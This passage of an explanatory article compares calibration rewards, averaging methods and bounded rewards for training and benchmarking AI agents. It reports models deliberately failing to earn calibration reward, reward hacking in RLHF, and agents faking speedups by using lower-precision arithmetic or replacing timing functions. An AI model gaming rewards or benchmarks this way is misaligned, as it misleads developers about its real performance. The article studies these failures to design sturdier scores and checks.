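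| Reward in training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness and log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On unfamiliar datasets the error was still large, at 0.21. The model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence, but prompting alone explains little of the improvement, because the correctness-only model still had a calibration error of 0.34 on HotpotQA when it wrote the same kind of analysis. In a separate run on mathematics, the Brier term lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed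 accuracy. A second model trained only to predict whether answers were right did equally well.

### When models learned to fail on purpose

Despite the theory, the log reward did not make the model give up on HotpotQA, but it did make the model give up completely on a simpler task from the same work. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the log term, it soon answered "−1", which is never right, with zero confidence on nearly every question. This gave it perfect calibration with 0 per cent accuracy. With the Brier term, it got 34.4 per cent right, with a calibration error of 0.02.

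The prompt in that task told the model it could answer −1 with zero confidence if it was really unsure. On HotpotQA, the model would have had to discover this strategy itself, which may be why it didn't use it. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the model's size.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) also found the strategy on real questions. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on several datasets. On their version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, the accuracies were as follows:

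| Reward in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With log, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| With log, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The relative losses are largest on hard questions, where the reward most favors giving up. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The Brier score fails at weight 2 because the best expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. Bounding the score guarantees that a safe weight exists, but the designer still has to choose one. Damani and colleagues also tried using only the Brier score as the reward, and accuracy fell to zero.

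The results varied widely between datasets. On the mathematics set DeepMath-103K, both the log reward with weight 1 and the Brier reward with weight 2 cut accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, the log reward lowered accuracy on hard problems only from 32.3 to 27.5 per cent, and the Brier reward with weight 2 hardly lowered it. The log reward with weight 0.19 did no visible harm on any of the four datasets. In theory the model could still gain by giving up when its chance of answering correctly was below about 1.3 per cent. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues recommend clipping confidence at 1/203, the level at which right and wrong answers earn the same reward.

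The work of Tan and colleagues also shows that a safe reward can be unbounded. One of theirs pays c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Claiming certainty and being wrong costs an infinite amount, but the best expected reward,

p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

rises steadily with p, so failing on purpose never pays. The threshold weight is 1/(1 − c), the mirror image of MacKay's earthquake score. The ordinary log term causes trouble only because it also punishes right answers without limit when the model has little confidence in them. In practice this reward worked about as well as the correctness reward on three datasets, but on DeepMath-103K it lowered accuracy on easy problems from 53.1 to 33.1 per cent. The incentives do not explain that drop.

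### Separating the answer from the confidence

A developer can avoid the conflict by training only the model's confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer each question, kept that answer fixed, and applied a clipped log reward only to the confidence. Because training never adjusts the answer, it cannot teach the model to answer wrongly on purpose. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and accuracy stayed at 63.1 per cent.

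The benefit carried over to medical questions, where the error fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but not to a test of common sense, where it was 0.282 before and 0.293 after. The model could only state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, so the log score's ability to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million was no use, and a Brier reward might have done as well.

Damani and colleagues tried the same separation with a Brier reward, starting from the model trained on correctness alone. The resulting model answered 62.0 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.03 when they trained the answer and the confidence together. Joint training seems to have some advantage, although the two runs also had different starting points.

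Forecasts of outside events don't create this conflict, because a model can't make an election easier to predict by answering badly. Ye and colleagues used a Brier reward for each forecast to train GLM-4.5-Air to search dated news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. On later events, its Brier score, summed over all possible outcomes, improved from 0.731 to 0.626, and its accuracy rose from 41.6 to 50.5 per cent.

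They also found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can spoil a proper score, because the spread of the rewards can depend on which outcome happened. In the limit of large groups, training then pushes forecasts toward probabilities proportional to

(true probability of the outcome) / (spread of the scores when that outcome happens)

Suppose rain has a 70 per cent chance and the scores vary twice as much when it stays dry. Dividing by this variation changes the training target for rain to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or 82 per cent. In experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's most likely outcome occurred, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem. Ye and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and Damani and colleagues all left the division out of their main training runs.

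## Robust averages and bounded rewards

A bounded score limits how much one result can score. Most benchmarks average the results of many tasks, and the type of average determines how much one extreme result can change the overall score. Suppose an agent changes the speed of one of ten programs and leaves the other nine unchanged.

| Average of the ten speedups | Tenth at 1,000× | Tenth at 1,000,000× | Tenth at 0.001× |
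|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 100.9 | 100,000.9 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The geometric mean multiplies the n speedups together and takes the nth root. The harmonic mean divides n by the sum of their reciprocals:

harmonic mean = n / Σ (1/s)

If each of the ten programs used to take an hour, a thousandfold speedup of one cuts the batch from ten hours to nine hours and 3.6 seconds. The batch runs 1.11 times as fast, which is the harmonic mean of the ten speedups.

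The geometric mean grows slowly, but it has no limit. If three of four tasks stay at 1× and the fourth reaches a billion, the geometric mean is 178. The harmonic mean of the same four tasks cannot exceed 4/3, however fast the fourth becomes. An agent that faked unlimited speedups on half of the tasks and left the rest at 1× would get a harmonic mean of 2. But a single very slow program can drag the harmonic mean almost to zero, so a benchmark that uses it needs a rule for failed runs.

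### How benchmarks choose

The benchmark *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to speed up real software. It rejects the geometric mean because agents can game it. In its example, a change makes one test ten times slower and another a thousand times faster. The geometric mean of these speedups is 10, and the harmonic mean is 0.2. But the harmonic mean can also hide a slowdown. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that speedups of 0.75× and 1,000× have a harmonic mean of about 1.5×. A designer who wants no test to get slower has to check each test separately.

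*GSO* uses the harmonic mean only within a task. Its main result is the share of its 102 tasks on which the agent's code is correct and reaches 95 per cent of the speed of a human expert's version, so one false result can add at most one percentage point. But on a task with two tests, an agent that cut one test's running time to almost nothing would pass even if the other ran at 48 per cent of the expert's speed. Thresholds are also sensitive to noise. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which repackages existing benchmarks for a common framework, found that the experts' own solutions failed 13 of the 102 tasks because their timings varied.

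The same framework reports a harmonic mean for AlgoTune, a benchmark of 154 tasks in which agents speed up algorithms. If the other 153 tasks stayed at 1×, an unlimited speedup on one task would raise the harmonic mean only to 1.007, while a billionfold speedup would raise the geometric mean to 1.14.

*InferenceBench* takes a geometric mean over just four scenarios. This stops the throughput scenario, which has far larger speedups than the others, from deciding the result alone, but it gives little protection against a false score. The false speedup of 6.4 million would have multiplied its agent's overall score by more than 25. With a harmonic mean of the same results, the score would have risen only from 3.9 to 5.2, but that would still have moved the agent from fifth place to second.

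In *Accelerate Bench*, agents get eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs, and the score is the share of running time saved, 1 − 1/s. A correct program that runs twice as fast earns 0.5, and no program can earn more than 1. Failed programs, and those that are no faster, earn zero. The average of these rewards ranks agents exactly as the harmonic mean does, because

harmonic mean = 1 / (1 − average reward)

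if results that earn zero count as 1×. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved 67.4 per cent on average and Claude Opus 5.5 saved 59.4 per cent, equivalent to harmonic means of 3.07 and 2.46. The geometric mean reverses the order, with 3.94 for Opus and 3.83 for Sonnet. Opus earned zero on three tasks because its provider's safety system stopped the runs, and the geometric mean lets very large speedups elsewhere make up for those zeros.

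*Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) argues that the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means cannot fairly summarize the speedups of different programs. In its example, one program takes three days and becomes 1.05 times as fast, while another takes three seconds and becomes three times as fast. The three means are 2.03, 1.77 and 1.56, although the two programs together finish only 1.05 times as fast. Weighting the harmonic mean by the original running times gives the correct 1.05. Liu and colleagues do this within each task by dividing the total old time by the total new time. Across tasks they use equal weights, which makes sense if a test program's running time has little to do with its importance.

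Forecasting benchmarks face the same problem in reverse, because they divide a model's error by the error of a simple baseline, and a ratio of zero is perfect. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, take the geometric mean of these ratios over 100 tasks and subtract it from 1. Without limits on the ratios, a model that matched the baseline on 99 tasks and made no error on the last would have a geometric mean of zero, and so a perfect score. They therefore clip every ratio to between 0.01 and 100 to limit the influence of extreme values. The same model still scores 4.5 per cent, as much as if its error were 4.5 per cent lower than the baseline's on every task. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark, uses the same limits.

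Shchur and colleagues also chose the geometric mean because it ranks models in the same order whatever the baseline, though they note that this holds only when no ratio is clipped. Suppose model A has ratios of 0.001 and 1 on two tasks, and model B has 0.01 and 0.5. Clipping raises A's 0.001 to 0.01, so A's geometric mean is 0.1 and B wins with a lower mean of 0.07. If the baseline had been ten times as accurate on the first task, the ratios there would be 0.01 and 0.1, and A would win with a mean of 0.1 against B's 0.22.

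### Interquartile means for game scores

Researchers who train agents on Atari video games usually rescale each score so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. This ratio has no upper limit, and it can become very large on games where humans do only slightly better than random play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports two agents that scored above 50 on the game James Bond. In a set of 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds about 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as going from random to human play on every game.

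The median avoids this, but an agent can score zero on almost half of the games without changing it. The median is also noisy. On a set of 26 games, Agarwal and colleagues needed about 100 training runs per game to detect a 10 per cent improvement reliably with it, and most papers used ten or fewer. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it because easy games such as Breakout and Boxing would otherwise inflate the average.

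Both reasons are sound, but the interquartile mean also ignores the worst quarter of runs, so an agent can get even worse at the games it plays worst without lowering its result. To count such failures, Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a human-level score of 1. Scores above 1 don't affect it. The agents they compared ranked differently depending on the measure.

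### Trimming the loss of a language model

Perplexity is calculated from the arithmetic mean of token losses, so a robust average could replace that mean too. In the ten-token text from the opening section, lowering the last token's probability from 1/16 to 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion) raised the perplexity from 4 to 48.5. The median loss is 2 bits in both cases, which corresponds to a perplexity of 4, and the median would still be 2 bits if the probability were zero. Dropping the highest and lowest losses and averaging the other eight gives a perplexity of 3.67 in all three cases.

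However, neither version is a proper score. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of many independent events has a 70 per cent chance. Forecasting 70 per cent gives a median loss of 0.36 nats, while forecasting 100 per cent gives a median loss of zero, because most of the events happen. Dropping only the worst 1 per cent of losses distorts the score less, but a model could then give zero probability to a set of tokens without penalty if they make up less than 1 per cent of the text.

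The trimmed tokens may be the ones that matter most. If one token in 200 is the dose of a drug, and a model gives the correct dose a probability of one in a million each time, these failures add 0.07 nats to the ordinary average and nothing to the trimmed one. An evaluator could instead report the ordinary average loss and the share of tokens whose loss exceeds 10 nats, which would include these at 13.8 nats each. Readers could then tell a few extreme failures from a general weakness of the model.

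### Bounded rewards in training

Limiting a reward during training affects what the agent learns, as well as how people rank it afterwards. DQN, DeepMind's Atari agent of the mid-2010s, counted every gain in points as 1 and every loss as −1. This let the same training settings work for games with very different scoring systems, but it also changed the goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but both count as 1 after clipping, so the agent learns to collect many rewards and has no reason to prefer large ones. The researchers still judged the agent by the real game score. By contrast, *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits human-normalized scores to between 0 and 1 only when comparing finished agents.

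For language models, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a smooth limit. A reward model gives the response a score r and a response from the original model a score r₀, and training uses

reward = σ(r − r₀), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

which always lies between 0 and 1. It equals the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new response. The reward is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.73 when the new response leads by 1 and 0.993 when it leads by 5. Going from a lead of 5 to a lead of 10 adds only 0.007.

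This also makes training favour consistency. A model whose responses always lead by 2 earns 0.88 on average. One whose responses lead by 10 half the time and by 0 otherwise earns 0.75, although its average lead is 5.

Fu and colleagues trained the small model Gemma2-2B for one pass through about 33,000 examples. They used PPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a second network, the critic, predicts future rewards. An AI judge then compared each trained model's responses with those of the original model. The win rates below include a correction for length because judges tend to prefer longer responses.

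| Reward in training | Win rate | Average length of response |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The clipped reward failed as badly as the raw one. Its limits depended on a running average, so they could rise along with the scores. The smoothed reward in CUDA-L1 had similar moving limits. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues capped the raw score at a fixed value, which reduced reward hacking.

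They conclude that a reward should have a limit and should rise quickly at first, then level off. The evidence for the limit is stronger than the evidence for the shape, since simple rescaling did almost as well as the sigmoid. But a limit alone was not enough. A sigmoid shifted to the right starts out nearly flat, which slowed early learning and led to reward hacking later. The raw score was also a weak baseline, because these runs used a very small penalty on KL divergence. In another test, a larger penalty improved the win rate with the reward unchanged.

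Fu and colleagues then compared the sigmoid with the raw score on four base models and a second dataset. With the raw score, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps and Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed, while both stayed stable with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. These comparisons used a different AI judge, and two of the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts on the sigmoid-trained Gemma2-2B. One preferred the trained model's response 70.0 per cent of the time and the other 71.5 per cent, close to the judge's 68.5 per cent.

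The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the benefit comes from keeping the critic's predictions stable. Another likely reason is that GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven responses lead by 5 and the eighth by 10, the sigmoid shrinks the gap to 0.007, but the division cancels this, so the eighth response gets the same advantage with or without the sigmoid.

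The sigmoid did little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main benefit was that the model stayed good for longer, which gave developers more time to stop before it declined. Kwa and colleagues proved that a heavy-tailed error lets the average reward grow without limit while KL divergence stays close to zero. A bounded reward rules this out, but a model can still learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

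### What a limit hides

Under the savings score of *Accelerate Bench*, speeding up a program from 10× to 100× adds 0.09, slightly less than speeding up an untouched program to 1.1×. For a task that involves solving a large system of equations, Liu and colleagues wrote their own direct solver, which reached 21.2× in the first round of tests, and an agent's solver reached 26.3×. The agent's program was about a quarter faster, but it would score 0.962, compared with 0.953 for theirs.

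This compression helps when measurements are noisy. Liu and colleagues found that one optimized program's running time varied by about 15 per cent between rounds. For a program with a 26× speedup, an error of that size changes the speedup by about 4 but the share of time saved by only 0.006.

A logarithm preserves more of the large gains and gives them more weight, because every doubling of speed adds the same amount. When Liu and colleagues rescored an earlier set of results from 12 agents, two tasks with very large speedups supplied 22 per cent of all points under the savings score and 38 per cent under the logarithm. The logarithm also put a different agent first. Capping it at a 4× speedup reduced the two tasks' share to 23 per cent and restored the original leader, but under the cap, 4× and 100× speedups receive the same score.

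A flat reward near the limit can be useful if high scores are mostly errors, as with a reward model, but it stops training from improving an agent that is already good. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every component developers add to a reward gives the model something new to exploit. Some components also break by accident. If rewards usually lie between −5 and 5 and a single faulty response scores 1,000, rescaling between the running minimum and maximum would squeeze all ordinary rewards into the range from 0 to about 0.01.

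Limiting a score also doesn't fix flaws in how it is measured. *SOL-ExecBench*, whose score was meant to stay between 0 and 1, still had to reject 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent of the total. The most common trick, in 259 submissions, was to compute with less precise numbers than the task required and convert the result at the end. Another 134 replaced the functions that measured time.

### Checking the measurement instead

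A validity gate decides whether a result counts, so designers can use one with any score. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests AI-written kernels for specialized AI processors, requires that the outputs and running times come from the submitted kernel. To enforce this, it tests kernels on hidden cases, checks every case separately and runs submissions in isolated processes. Such a gate can stop a false 2× speedup as well as a false 2,000× one, whereas a cap at 50× or a robust average would leave the false 2× in place.

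Gates can themselves be faulty, so designers should test them. Liu and colleagues submitted 14 programs with known properties to the gates for two of their tasks. All six valid programs passed, and each of the eight invalid ones failed the check it was meant to fail. This shows that the gates catch tricks their designers thought of, but an agent may find others. That is one reason *InferenceBench* adds a judge that reads the whole record of a run.

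Some problems with unbounded metrics are best checked for before evaluation begins. The scaled errors that *fev-bench* averages become extremely large when a series has barely changed in the past, because the denominator is then close to zero. Shchur and colleagues verified that none of their tasks had this problem. A benchmark that removes such series from its data has less need to clip the results.

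A plausibility limit compares a result with what should be possible. *SOL-ExecBench*'s estimate of the hardware's fastest time is a good limit because it is based on the machine. The best human result is a poor limit because it would have ruled out the agent's equation solver and some of the code in *GSO*. In one *GSO* case, a model sped up the reading of image files by loading only the essential metadata instead of decompressing whole frames, while the human expert had made only a simple check. *GSO* reports raw speedups next to its bounded main result so that readers can see such cases. *AscendGYM* (2026), another kernel benchmark, reports both a geometric mean and the share of tasks above a chosen speedup.

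When a limit is based on human performance, it therefore makes sense to inspect a suspicious result before rejecting it. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, implausible speedups of more than 1,000× revealed that the agents had exploited the test. But inspecting only the outliers misses cheating that produces modest gains. For example, computing in 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers might only double a program's speed, so a reviewer who looked only at speedups above 100× would miss it. Reviewers can catch more of these cases by also reading a random sample of the ordinary results.
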